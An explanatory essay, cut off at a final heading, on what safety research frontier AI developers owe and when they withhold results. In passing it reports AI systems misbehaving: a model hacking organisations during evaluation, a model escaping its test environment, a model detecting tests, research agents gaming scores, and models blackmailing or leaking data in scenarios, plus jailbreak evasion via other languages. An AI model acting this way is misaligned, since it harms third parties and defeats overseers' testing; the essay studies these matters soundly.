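# The safety research obligations of frontier AI developers

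## What frontier developers have been asked to do

Frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Since 2023 governments have asked them not only to make safe products but also to do safety research and share it. Safety research is work to find, measure or reduce the harms an AI system could cause. These harms include deliberate misuse (such as fraud and cyberattacks), loss of human control over a system, and slower effects on jobs and public debate. People who think this research matters disagree about who is obliged to do it. Some believe developers have a special duty to do it and to be open about it. Others would let each company decide what to study and publish, because publication can itself do harm. Still others would rather rely on researchers whom the developers neither pay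 nor control.

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) is a detailed early statement of what governments wanted from developers. Officials published it on 27 October, five days before Britain hosted an international AI Safety Summit. They had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the summit, and the government listed seven that did: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The paper accompanied those policies and described nine kinds of safety practice, including research on risks, that readers could compare with each company's policy. Officials called the list "a potential menu" and told readers not to treat it as "government policy that must be enacted".

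Its key terms are broad. "Frontier AI" means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, so a developer that stops improving its models may no longer count as a frontier developer. "Safety" means "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI", with no threshold of severity, so the harms include both a biased answer to a job applicant and help with a biological weapon.

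### Two premises and four practices

Officials gave two reasons for asking developers in particular. They wrote that these companies are "uniquely positioned" to study the risks of frontier AI, because they hold the computing power, data, talent and technical know-how, and called them "gatekeepers to information that is critical for research on AI risks". The first reason supports asking developers to do research themselves, while the second supports asking them to give outsiders access to information, however good their own researchers are. In the summary the UK government went further and credited developers with a "particular responsibility and capability" to do this research, but that phrase includes no argument that the capability creates the responsibility.

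Four practices follow. The basic one is to do the research, and officials listed ten areas for it:

- interpretability and explainability, or how a model works inside and why it behaves as it does
- evaluation of what a model can do and where it fails
- robustness against attack
- reliability and controllability, often called alignment: whether a system acts as its designers intended
- bias and discrimination
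- privacy
- hallucinations, the false statements that language models generate
- cybersecurity
- criminal use
- other societal harms, such as psychological harm and misinformation

Findings in these areas can be plain. An evaluation might show that a new model can break into a test network that the previous version could not. Robustness research might find that a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it one time in ten in a less common language. A study of hallucinations might show that a model invents more court cases as a lawyer's questions become more specific.

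The list includes both work that a company would probably fund anyway and work that it might not. Customers want fewer hallucinations and better security, but few choose a chatbot because its developer has measured its effect on employment. A developer could publish regularly under most of the ten headings while avoiding the questions it least wants to answer.

When a developer identifies a probable and serious harm from its own system, it should investigate whether a defensive tool could reduce that harm. For misinformation, the paper gives the example of watermarking, which marks AI-generated content so that others can recognise it. Officials wanted such tools ready by the time a system was released, and they accepted that a developer might have to delay the release until they were. They also saw a reason to keep some tools out of general circulation, because an attacker who can study a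 detector can learn to evade it.

Developers need outside help to study their systems' effects on society. A developer knows what users ask its model to do, but usually not what happens to them afterwards. Officials therefore suggested that developers work with external researchers and with third-party data owners, organisations whose records could show a system's effects when combined with the developer's own. They gave internet platforms as an example. A payroll firm would be another. The developer's logs might show that bookkeepers have handed much of their work to a model, and the payroll records might show whether their employers then hired fewer bookkeepers. Privacy-enhancing technologies, which allow analysis of combined records without exposing individual entries, could protect confidential data. The developer could also lend computing power. The paper advises companies against "withholding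 access based on previous or expected criticism".

The guidance gives five paragraphs of advice on building tools but only one sentence on publishing, and the exception to publishing differs between the summary and the body. In the summary, developers should share the products of their risk research except where sharing "might cause harm". In the body, officials encourage sharing "in the absence of sufficiently substantial downsides". The body's wording sets a higher bar than possible harm, but it covers any kind of downside, which a company might take to include the loss of a trade secret or bad press. Neither version specifies who decides whether the exception applies, so in practice the company does.

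### Doing, publishing and letting others do

These practices involve three separate promises: to do research, to publish it, and to let other people do it. A company can keep one without keeping the others. For example, it might run a large research group but publish little, or publish a great deal but deny outside researchers access to its systems.

The promises also differ in who would notice a breach. When a company cuts back its safety research, its staff know, but outsiders see only what it publishes. They would struggle to distinguish a company that studies its systems but doesn't publish the results from one that doesn't study them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues faced this problem when scoring sixteen companies. They counted only what the companies had disclosed, and conceded that a company might be keeping a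 promise without leaving public evidence.

A single withheld result is even harder to detect, because outsiders may not know the study took place. Publication is easier to check when it is tied to a public event. If a developer has promised a report with every major model, anyone can see when a model launches without one.

Of the three promises, the promise of access is the one outsiders are most likely to catch a company breaking. A researcher whose application fails, or whose account the company closes in the middle of a test, finds out and can complain. But she may not learn the reason, and she can infer little from one refusal about how the company treats everyone else.

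### The wording companies accepted

Three months before the British paper, companies had made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The preface to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) refers to "a profound obligation to behave responsibly". According to Wang and colleagues, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed that September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

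The seventh commitment, the one on research, is headed "Prioritize research on societal risks posed by AI systems". Under it, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research" and protecting privacy and children. This wording leaves open how much they must do. The companies promise to prioritise research but don't say what it would come ahead of. Empowering a trust and safety team, the staff who deal with abuse of a company's products, could mean giving it a veto over launches or hiring two more people. A single decent paper would count as advancing research. The word "generally" weakens the commitment further, as does the lack of a budget, a deadline or an inspector.

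Wang and colleagues scored this commitment with four yes-or-no questions: whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. They had to supply their own test for "empower", under which a company must identify such a team and show that the team has adequate resources or the authority to act. None of the four questions covers whether research took priority over anything else, so the scoring doesn't test the prioritization that the heading calls for. Across all eight commitments, two scorers working separately agreed on 363 of 480 judgements before discussion, and the researchers named ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreement. They singled out the research commitment as the clearest case of vagueness.

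Other parts of the White House text are firmer. In the first commitment, the companies promise to advance research on interpretability and robustness against misuse. In the fourth, they promise bounties or prizes for outsiders who report flaws. In the sixth, they promise to publish a report for every significant new model within scope, including the safety evaluations they ran, though they may leave out results on dangerous capabilities if disclosing them would be irresponsible.

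In July, these model-specific promises covered only models more powerful than any company had yet released. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covers any model more powerful than the signatory's own best, so it also applies to companies well behind the leaders.

The commitments tie publication to product launches and involve outsiders mostly as testers and finders of flaws. The research commitment does not cover publishing the research or letting anyone else do it. Suppose a company spent two years studying how its chatbot affects teenagers and disliked the results. The reporting commitment would oblige it to discuss societal risks when it next launched a major model, but the company could probably do so in general terms and keep the study private.

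In its 2023 code of conduct, the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, asked developers more firmly to do safety research than to publish it. Under the research action in the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, organisations "commit to conducting, collaborating on and investing in research" that advances safety, security and trustworthiness, but are only "encouraged to share research and best practices on risk mitigation". A company can meet the commitment to collaborate by working with a partner of its own choosing, without opening its systems to independent study.

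The G7 code is "voluntary guidance". It uses the language of commitment, which is odd because companies did not sign it as they had signed the White House text. To follow up on the code, the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, launched a questionnaire in February 2025 through which organisations report on their own practices, described in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among those that pledged to take part, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). The first round produced 25 reports, which anyone can read and compare.

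The OECD's questions cover safety research, but companies choose what to write about themselves, and CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that the OECD treats participation as neither endorsement nor certification.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies accepted a further set of voluntary commitments. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, holds the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine of the companies had already signed in Washington: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025).

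The Seoul text mentions research in a single clause, within a list of eight "current best practices" that closely follows the White House commitments. The companies affirm that they will "prioritize research on societal risks posed by frontier AI models and systems". The text's more specific commitments concern severe risks. They require companies to keep investing in their ability to assess and reduce those risks, which in practice requires some research, but again they specify no amount.

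They also promise to be open about how they carry out these undertakings, except where openness would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. The commercial exception is explicit here, whereas the British officials had left readers to infer it. Companies must also explain how, "if at all", they involve governments, academics, civil society and the public in assessing risks, so a company that involves none of them can comply by saying so.

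At Seoul, each company promised to publish, by the next summit in France, a safety framework setting out how it will assess severe risks and when it would hold a model back. Because this promise has a definite product and a deadline, it is possible to count how many companies have kept it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve of the twenty companies that had signed by December 2025 had published such a policy by then. There can be no comparable figure for how many had prioritised research, because the companies never agreed what would count as doing so.

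## The case that developers have a special duty

On the special-duty view, frontier developers owe more safety research, and more openness about it, than universities, governments or ordinary software companies do. British officials made a similar claim in 2023 but didn't argue for it. Supporters can give four reasons: developers create the risk, only they can study it properly, they hold information that others need, and they profit. Advocates often fail to separate these reasons, which lead to different duties.

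### Creating the risk

People who expose others to a danger should find out how large it is. This argument assumes that the developer's conduct adds to the danger, and that the people exposed can't easily check or avoid it. A pensioner who loses her savings to a scam written with a chatbot never agreed to the chatbot's release and could not have tested it.

In *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001), the political philosopher David Miller asked who should fix a bad situation when several people could, and he included having caused it among the connections that can make a particular person responsible. Miller was writing about existing harm. For a risk, the duty has to begin earlier, while there is time to learn something and change course.

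Product liability law requires manufacturers to research the dangers of their products. In Borel v. Fibreboard (1973), a US appeals court ruled against asbestos manufacturers whose products had made an insulation worker, Clarence Borel, fatally ill. The court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their own product and said they must test it, with research in proportion to the danger. They therefore could not plead ignorance of a hazard they had never looked for. By the same reasoning, the maker of a frontier model would owe more research than the maker of a spelling checker.

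The legal duty is narrower than the moral one. Many American courts do not treat a failure to test as a wrong in itself, and an injured person must show a defective design or an inadequate warning. Product law also centres on goods that a company has sold, but some of the clearest recent harms came from models under test. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs in July 2026 and found that its AI model Claude had hacked three organisations. The moral argument covers those organisations whether or not they were customers.

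An asbestos manufacturer had a duty to test its product for its customers' safety, even if its rivals would have sold asbestos anyway. By the same reasoning, an AI developer would still have a duty to study the risk it creates, even if its rivals would have created the same risk.

A company that causes a risk has a duty to study its own systems and act on the results. According to *Affirmative safety* (2024), governments at the 2023 summit recognised a duty of the same scope, under which developers must ensure "the safety of their systems". The argument doesn't require a company to give independent researchers access, since it could hire a competent contractor and fix what the contractor finds. It also doesn't require research on a rival's model or on basic questions about how neural networks work. The argument is harder to apply when many parties contribute to an effect. If fewer firms hire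 junior bookkeepers, for example, several developers and thousands of employers will have contributed.

### Being the only one able

The argument from capacity rests on the premises that somebody needs to do the research and that nobody else can do it nearly as well as the developers. Its best-known precursor is Peter Singer's argument in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) that a person who can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable importance ought to do so. In Singer's example, a passer-by ought to wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child. If she is the only passer-by, she can't leave the rescue to someone else.

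Some questions can be studied only with materials that the developer alone holds. A checkpoint, a copy of a model saved partway through training, may exist only on the company's servers, where the company chooses to keep it. A water company with the only key to a reservoir can test the water itself or lend the key to the city's inspectors, but it can't reasonably refuse to do either. Similarly, a developer's exclusive capacity supports a duty to do the research or give access to people who will. That capacity does not by itself create a duty to publish.

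Skilled people have been the least exclusive of the developers' advantages, because universities can hire alignment researchers too. AI systems that do research could change this. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study with a co-author at Berkeley, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 work in parallel on one fault at a time. The ten faults included deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score on public tests and tried again, for up to 48 hours. A separate evaluator kept another test hidden and disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten faults, the model trained with the top-scoring method did better on the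 hidden test than the untrained model.

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, covering seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because the people had up to eight hours to write a proposal and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' best score was the highest of about 150. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. The difference in cost is easier to interpret. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the people were paid $150 an hour.

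Researchers outside Anthropic could have done most of this work. The code is public, anyone can download the small models, and $4 per agent-hour is the price of using the model through its public interface. A university department could afford to run five agents for 48 hours, which would cost about $960 plus chip rental.

Chen and colleagues had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, improve an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, an experiment no outsider could have tried without Anthropic's permission. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 brought the checkpoint to 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Developers also have their newest models before anyone else does, sometimes for a long time. OpenAI, for example, halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, as KTVU reports. If research skill keeps improving with each model, company staff will have a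 better research assistant than outsiders during every such gap. But a company can lend outsiders a model more easily than it can lend them its best scientist.

The agents worked on faults for which good tests already existed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research also includes important tasks without clear criteria for success, where people struggle to check the answers. Automated researchers could then produce convincing work containing errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice. Even with clear tests, Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to try to get a luckier score. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, the scarce workers are the people who can find these errors. Some of them work outside the developers and can check only what the companies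 publish.

### Holding what others need

A company that knows of a danger should tell the people it threatens if they can't find out otherwise and the harm a warning would prevent outweighs the burden of giving it. Similarly, under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, a seller has to warn customers even after the sale if it knows or should know of a substantial risk, if it can identify and reach the people who are unaware of it, and if the risk is serious enough to justify the effort. By the same reasoning, a developer that discovered its model misreading the dosage of a common drug would owe hospitals a warning.

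The most direct argument for publishing concerns the models' dangers, and some writers extend it to the science behind them. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for frontier companies to disclose more, so that outside experts can project trends and other scientists can do better work on alignment and security. It presents this as a return to an older norm, under which OpenAI described the architecture, training recipe and data of GPT-3 in 2020. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* goes further and favours making AI research public, so that people can learn which parts are frightening and stop doing them.

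The extension is weaker than the original argument because a training recipe, unlike a warning about dosages, helps others build a competing model. Nate Soares made this point in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, written just before the 2023 British summit. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that regards smarter-than-human AI as a threat to human survival. Soares thinks that publishing algorithmic ideas already does more harm than good, because it adds competitors and makes the race harder to slow. He shares this reason for secrecy with the companies, although he is one of their harshest critics. The next section covers their other reasons.

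A duty to share results also doesn't cover questions a company has never studied. For example, a company that has not studied its teenage users has no results about them to share. On its own, the duty could even discourage research, which is why the words "should know" in the legal version matter.

### Taking the profit

The last argument assumes that developers profit from an activity that puts other people partly at risk, and that those who profit should bear the burden. In *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), the political theorist Daniel Butt argued that people who gain from a wrong can owe something to its victims even if they did not commit it. To apply this to a developer, a critic has to show some wrong, such as exposing people to serious risk without their consent, because profiting from a safe and useful product does not create that kind of debt.

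Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* treats limited liability, under which shareholders can lose no more than they invested, as a privilege that states grant on the understanding that insurance, regulation or compensation will cover the harm a firm does to others. Nobody can compensate the victims of a catastrophe on the scale that AI companies warn of. The article concludes that these companies should not sell shares to the public until Congress has set up licensing, independent testing and liability. Its premise also supports a duty to pay for safety research, since it would be unfair for investors to keep the gains while other people bore the largest losses.

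Profiting from frontier AI justifies only a duty to pay for safety research, which a company could meet by giving money to a university without running any experiments itself. Profit is also a poor basis for a duty specific to developers, because chip makers and cloud companies profit from frontier AI too, while a developer that loses money would owe nothing, however dangerous its models.

### Why companies left to themselves do too little

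Even managers who accept all four arguments have a financial reason to hold back on safety research. In an invented example, a study of how models leak private data costs 10 and saves the company that does it 6. Publishing the study would also save each of three rivals 6 and be worth 40 to the public. The total value would be 6 + 18 + 40 = 64, more than six times the cost, but no company does the study because whichever one did would lose 4.

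The economists Richard Nelson, in 1959, and Kenneth Arrow, in 1962, argued that private firms invest too little in knowledge, including basic research, because much of its value goes to others.

In the example, the four companies could split the cost, each paying 2.5 for a benefit of 6. But each would do better still by letting the other three pay and reading the results for free. Sharing the cost also depends on the study being worth 24 to the companies together. A study of unemployment might save them nothing and still be worth 40 to the public, in which case they would not agree to fund it.

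Publication accounts for 58 of the 64. Requiring the company to do the study but letting it keep the results private would leave it 4 worse off and give its rivals and the public nothing. Requiring only publication would have no effect, because the company would have no study to publish.

A government could spend 10 in taxes and produce the same 64, so the example doesn't show who should pay. The argument about causing harm supports charging the developer if part of the 40 is damage its own products would otherwise do. MIRI's Soares suggests charging for that damage by having independent actuaries estimate the risk each company creates and making the company pay a premium to the people it endangers. If the leak study cut that premium by 5, the company would gain 11 from spending 10 and would have a reason to do the study without being told to.

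### How much

None of the four arguments gives an amount, but several people have proposed one. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in 2024) called for at least one-third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The paper addressed public funders as well as major technology companies, so the figure is not purely a claim about what developers owe. It described this share as comparable to spending on AI capabilities, but at the one-third minimum, safety would get half as much as capabilities if all the remaining money went to them.

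*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that in 2023 OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, spread over four years, to work on aligning superintelligence. The words "to date" fix the amount, so it becomes a smaller share of the company's computing power as the total grows. If the total rose tenfold, the commitment would equal 2% of it.

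In August 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposed that the US government require frontier developers to devote a minimum share of all their computing power to safety research that they publish, or donate that share to outside safety nonprofits. For example, 25% might go to safety and 70% to serving customers, leaving 5% for building stronger models. The group would start the safety share at about 5%, low enough to do no great harm if companies misused all of it, and raise it as the rules improved.

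The AI Futures Project would enforce the requirement by making companies publish their results and most of their code. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, since much work is both. With publication, a company that labels capability research as safety research pays for it and shares the benefit with every competitor. However, researchers may avoid testing the company's real production systems for fear of revealing them, which makes their work less useful. The group would therefore allow exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's architecture, and have auditors with full access to the records judge further requests.

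The one-third and 25% proposals are further apart than they look. Gan models a company that uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. If computing power were its whole research budget, the one-third proposal would raise safety research from 5% to about 18% of its total computing power. Under the 25% proposal, safety would take five-sixths of the company's research spending, because so little would remain for capabilities.

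Gan argues that who should give up computing power for safety work depends mainly on whether customers could use the capacity that capability research will free once it is finished. If they could, slowing that research would deprive them of a great deal, and taking computing power from customers now does less harm. If they could not, capability research should contribute too. According to one developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. At that level, Gan finds that taking computing power from capability research does less harm either way. In his main scenario, customers give up about a ninth of the service they would otherwise have received, most of the extra safety work comes early, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75%, a figure taken from an AI Futures Project scenario, to 51%. If the chance starts at 25% instead,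 it falls to 14%. These figures illustrate the trade-off and are not estimates of the real danger.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes specifying which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks, and encouraging companies to move resources out of that research once it crosses a threshold. They could shift these resources to safety research or to spreading existing AI more widely. The amount would depend on the danger, as it did in the asbestos ruling, rather than being a standing share, but someone would have to measure the danger first.

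### Two objections

One objection is that being able to help does not oblige anyone to. A retired surgeon has no duty to keep operating, even if few people share her skill. Singer's example is also persuasive largely because the rescuer sacrifices so little. Giving up a third of a research budget is a much larger sacrifice than getting one's shoes wet.

The objection succeeds when the only reason to assign research to a developer is that it has the capacity to do it. Google has no special duty to study a rival's chatbot merely because it could do so well, and basic research on neural networks is a job for public funders as much as for companies. But the objection fails if the developer also made the system that needs studying, just as the surgeon's position changes if the patient is bleeding because of an operation she performed. Most of the work that supporters of a special duty want from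 developers concerns the developers' own models. For that work, the argument from causing establishes the duty, and capacity explains why an outsider can't simply take it over.

The other objection is that research can make it seem acceptable to build something that nobody should build. MIRI's Soares came close to this in 2023, when he criticised the British request that companies "identify and address the emerging risks" of AI. He thought the wording suggested that companies would watch their models for bad behaviour, fix it and carry on. In his view, current methods could probably never scale safely to superintelligence, in which case the right response to a finding might be to abandon the method. He wanted an indefinite pause, and thought testing was mainly valuable because it could make the need for a shutdown obvious sooner. He left alignment research off his list of priorities for governments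 because he doubted that the relevant people could tell whether it was making progress.

Events in 2026 support both sides. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that testers found GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

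But companies have also slowed down to do safety work. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after a model escaped its test environment. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in November Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Both steps fall far short of what Soares wants. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay, he called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

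Developers can owe safety research even though, as Soares's objection shows, research is not enough. People who want a pause need evidence to persuade everyone else, and during a pause hundreds of millions of people would still be using existing models, which someone should study. Because research is not enough, developers also need a rule, fixed in advance, for when a bad or inconclusive result stops the next model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one in November 2026, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. Developers would agree on limits to how powerful their models may become, and would not cross them until researchers' ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. He did not say where the first limit should be or when it might take effect.

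## The case for leaving publication to the company

On the company-discretion view, a developer should decide for itself which safety findings to publish, when, and in how much detail. People who hold this view can accept that developers owe the world safety research, but they think the people who ran a study can best judge what publishing it would do. An outsider couldn't judge whether a finding should stay secret without first learning it. Wrongly withholding a result is also easier to correct than wrongly publishing it, because the company can still release it later but can't take it back once it is public.

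Compulsory publication might also discourage companies from running studies whose results could hurt them, and make their staff write more guardedly. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) cites a study of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, where publishing detailed transcripts seemed to stifle dissent and lower the quality of debate.

How far these arguments go depends on why a company would want to withhold a particular result.

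### Telling attackers about a weakness

Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. For example, a safety team might discover a way of phrasing requests that gets its model to explain how to make a nerve agent. Publishing the discovery would prompt other developers to check their models but would also teach the technique to people who want to make a nerve agent.

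*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes what determines whether publishing a weakness helps attackers or defenders more. Attackers' gain depends on whether they would have found the weakness anyway and whether they can use what they read. Publication helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. Defenders' gain depends on whether they already knew about the weakness, how many of them would work on a fix, whether an effective fix exists, and how hard the fix is to distribute.

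By these tests, computer-security researchers are often right to publish software flaws after warning the vendor. A programmer can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Software flaws are also fairly easy to find, so attackers may know about them already.

A flaw in an AI model is harder to patch than a software bug. A programmer can trace a bug to particular lines of code and rewrite them. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can point to the few that make it answer a question about nerve agents. Developers usually train the model further on examples of the harmful request, or add a filter that blocks it. Either remedy may stop the known phrasing but miss the same request when it is written in Welsh or split across five messages. Further training can also make the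 model refuse legitimate chemistry questions. A company can update a model on its own servers for everyone at once, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Shevlane and Dafoe were more concerned with weaknesses in society than with flaws in models. In one case they describe, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The attack exploited people's useful habit of trusting a familiar voice, which no software update can remove. Detection helps only partly. A University of Washington team built a model called Grover that wrote fake news, along with a detector for it. The articles that got past the detector were harder to catch, unless the team retrained it on many of them. Attackers can also use some defences. The UK government warned that someone could train a more aggressive model using a classifier that rates how aggressive a text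 is.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more to help misuse than to prevent it in a significant fraction of cases. They left out the wider benefits of publication, such as scientific progress. They also focused on deliberate misuse, so their conclusion doesn't apply to research that wouldn't help an attacker, such as a study showing that a model flatters its users or gives women worse medical advice.

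Critics of secrecy often reply that attackers will discover withheld research anyway. When OpenAI delayed releasing the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model to show that the delay was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that researchers should consider all potential attackers, not only the most capable, and that many people can copy an idea that few could have come up with. They also reject the excuse that another team will soon publish the same thing, arguing that a researcher should ask what decision she would want the whole field to make.

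AI agents that do research have since complicated this calculation. An agent that can read a paper and repeat its experiments lets less skilled attackers use the paper, but it may also help them make the discovery without it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of these systems, describes the balance between defense and offense as unsettled, because the same system can speed up research for both and no public benchmark measures which gains more.

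Researchers can also publish part of a result. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) measures how people can manipulate the sources that AI search tools cite. The team published its measurements because defenders needed them to set priorities and manipulators could already buy the know-how from firms that sell such services. It withheld the templates for generating the content.

### Research that improves both safety and capability

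A company may also withhold a safety method because it would make other people's models more capable. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers and choose the better ones. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the original model so that its answers get higher predicted scores. Researchers who were worried about alignment developed the method in the late 2010s as a first step towards systems that do what people want. It also helped to turn models that only continued a text into assistants that people would pay for, including ChatGPT in 2022.

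Critics think RLHF sped up the commercial race more than it improved safety. Its defenders reply that simpler methods, such as training on good sample conversations, would have worked nearly as well, that someone would have developed RLHF anyway, and that nobody could study its failures before it existed. Both sides are guessing what would have happened if the method had stayed secret.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely safety scores follow capability. They gave each model a capability score, based on the single dimension that best explained the differences between models across a set of capability benchmarks, and checked whether models with higher scores also did better on safety benchmarks. For two common tests of alignment with human preferences, the correlations were 78.7% and 62.1%. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on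 average, so these alignment tests tracked capability about as closely as capability benchmarks tracked one another.

Other safety tests follow capability less closely, and the result can depend on the scoring. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied a benchmark on which models judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Across 20 models, the correlation with a general knowledge test was 0.71 when the score rewarded both catching unsafe records and clearing harmless ones, but 0.16 when it counted only harmless records. On a separate test of 21 models in fictional scenarios, the more knowledgeable models were generally more likely to blackmail people or leak information (the correlation between knowledge and safe behaviour was −0.44).

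A company therefore can't assume that all safety research is also capability research. But these figures compare existing models and don't show what a new method would do for a rival, so the company would have to test the method. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would pay only for safety projects whose measured correlation with capability stayed below a threshold. A reviewer could ask for a similar figure before accepting that a method was too powerful to publish.

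### Training data, rivals, time and bad press

Language models learn from text on the web, including papers about language models. A detailed account of how a model lied to its testers might teach a later model that AI systems lie in that situation. It might also help the later model recognise the test, which would then no longer show how the model behaves when it does not detect one. The size of these effects is uncertain, since a few papers are a tiny share of the trillions of words in a training set, which already includes many stories about machines that deceive people. Researchers can add a distinctive string of characters to a paper so that developers can find the paper and exclude it from training, but this works only if developers look for the string. These risks are a better reason to withhold full transcripts than to withhold the finding.

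Publication can also help competitors. Business customers pay for reliability, and a company that explains how it made its chatbot more reliable gives away part of what it sells. But its competitors' users benefit too, as in the earlier example of the data-leak study. Companies can sometimes protect their secrets without hiding the evidence. Navaie (2026) points out in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that drug companies publish trial protocols and data on side effects without revealing how they synthesise the drug.

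Some results probably stay unpublished simply because writing a paper takes weeks that the researcher could spend on the next experiment, and the finding may be small. Stricter standards add to this work. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal addressed to a leading machine-learning conference, concedes a real risk that companies would turn to outlets without peer review, but relies on the conference's prestige to keep them. A two-page note would take a company much less time than a paper, although outsiders would find it harder to check.

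Finally, publication can bring bad press and lawsuits. A company that publishes a test in which its model blackmails a fictional employee can expect headlines about blackmail, while a rival that never ran the test avoids them. An injured user could also cite an internal study as proof that the company knew of the danger. It is unfair to punish a company for running the test, but requiring its rivals to run it too would address that better than letting every company withhold its results.

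### Telling the reasons apart

Bostrom's information hazards include information that damages a firm's competitive position, intellectual property or reputation, as well as information that helps an enemy. A company can therefore truthfully call almost any awkward result an information hazard, whether publishing it would harm the public or the company's shareholders.

Outsiders often don't learn why research was withheld. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), a review of research papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, found that 50% withheld their code, but only 7% explicitly described this as a security measure. The other researchers may have been cautious, busy or possessive. A company's conduct can offer some clues to its motives.

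| Reason for withholding | Whom it mainly protects | What outsiders could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers could use it | The public | The company warns other developers privately and publishes once a fix works |
| It makes models more capable | The public if it slows everyone, the firm if it slows only rivals | Whether the company uses the method in its own models |
| Later models could learn from it | The public | The company publishes the finding without the transcripts |
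| It helps rivals | The firm | The company also refuses to share it with rivals in confidence |
| Writing it up takes time | The firm, or the public if staff use the time for more safety research | Good and bad results wait equally long |
| It brings bad press or legal risk | The firm | Flattering results appear sooner and in more detail |

A pattern of publication decisions can reveal a company's motive, though a single decision seldom does. If a company publishes every test that its model passed and calls all the failures too dangerous to describe, fear of helping attackers doesn't explain the pattern well, because the company could have published the number of failures without describing them. Still, a company with a selfish motive may be right about the danger, so exposing the motive doesn't settle whether it should publish.

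### Four choices for one result

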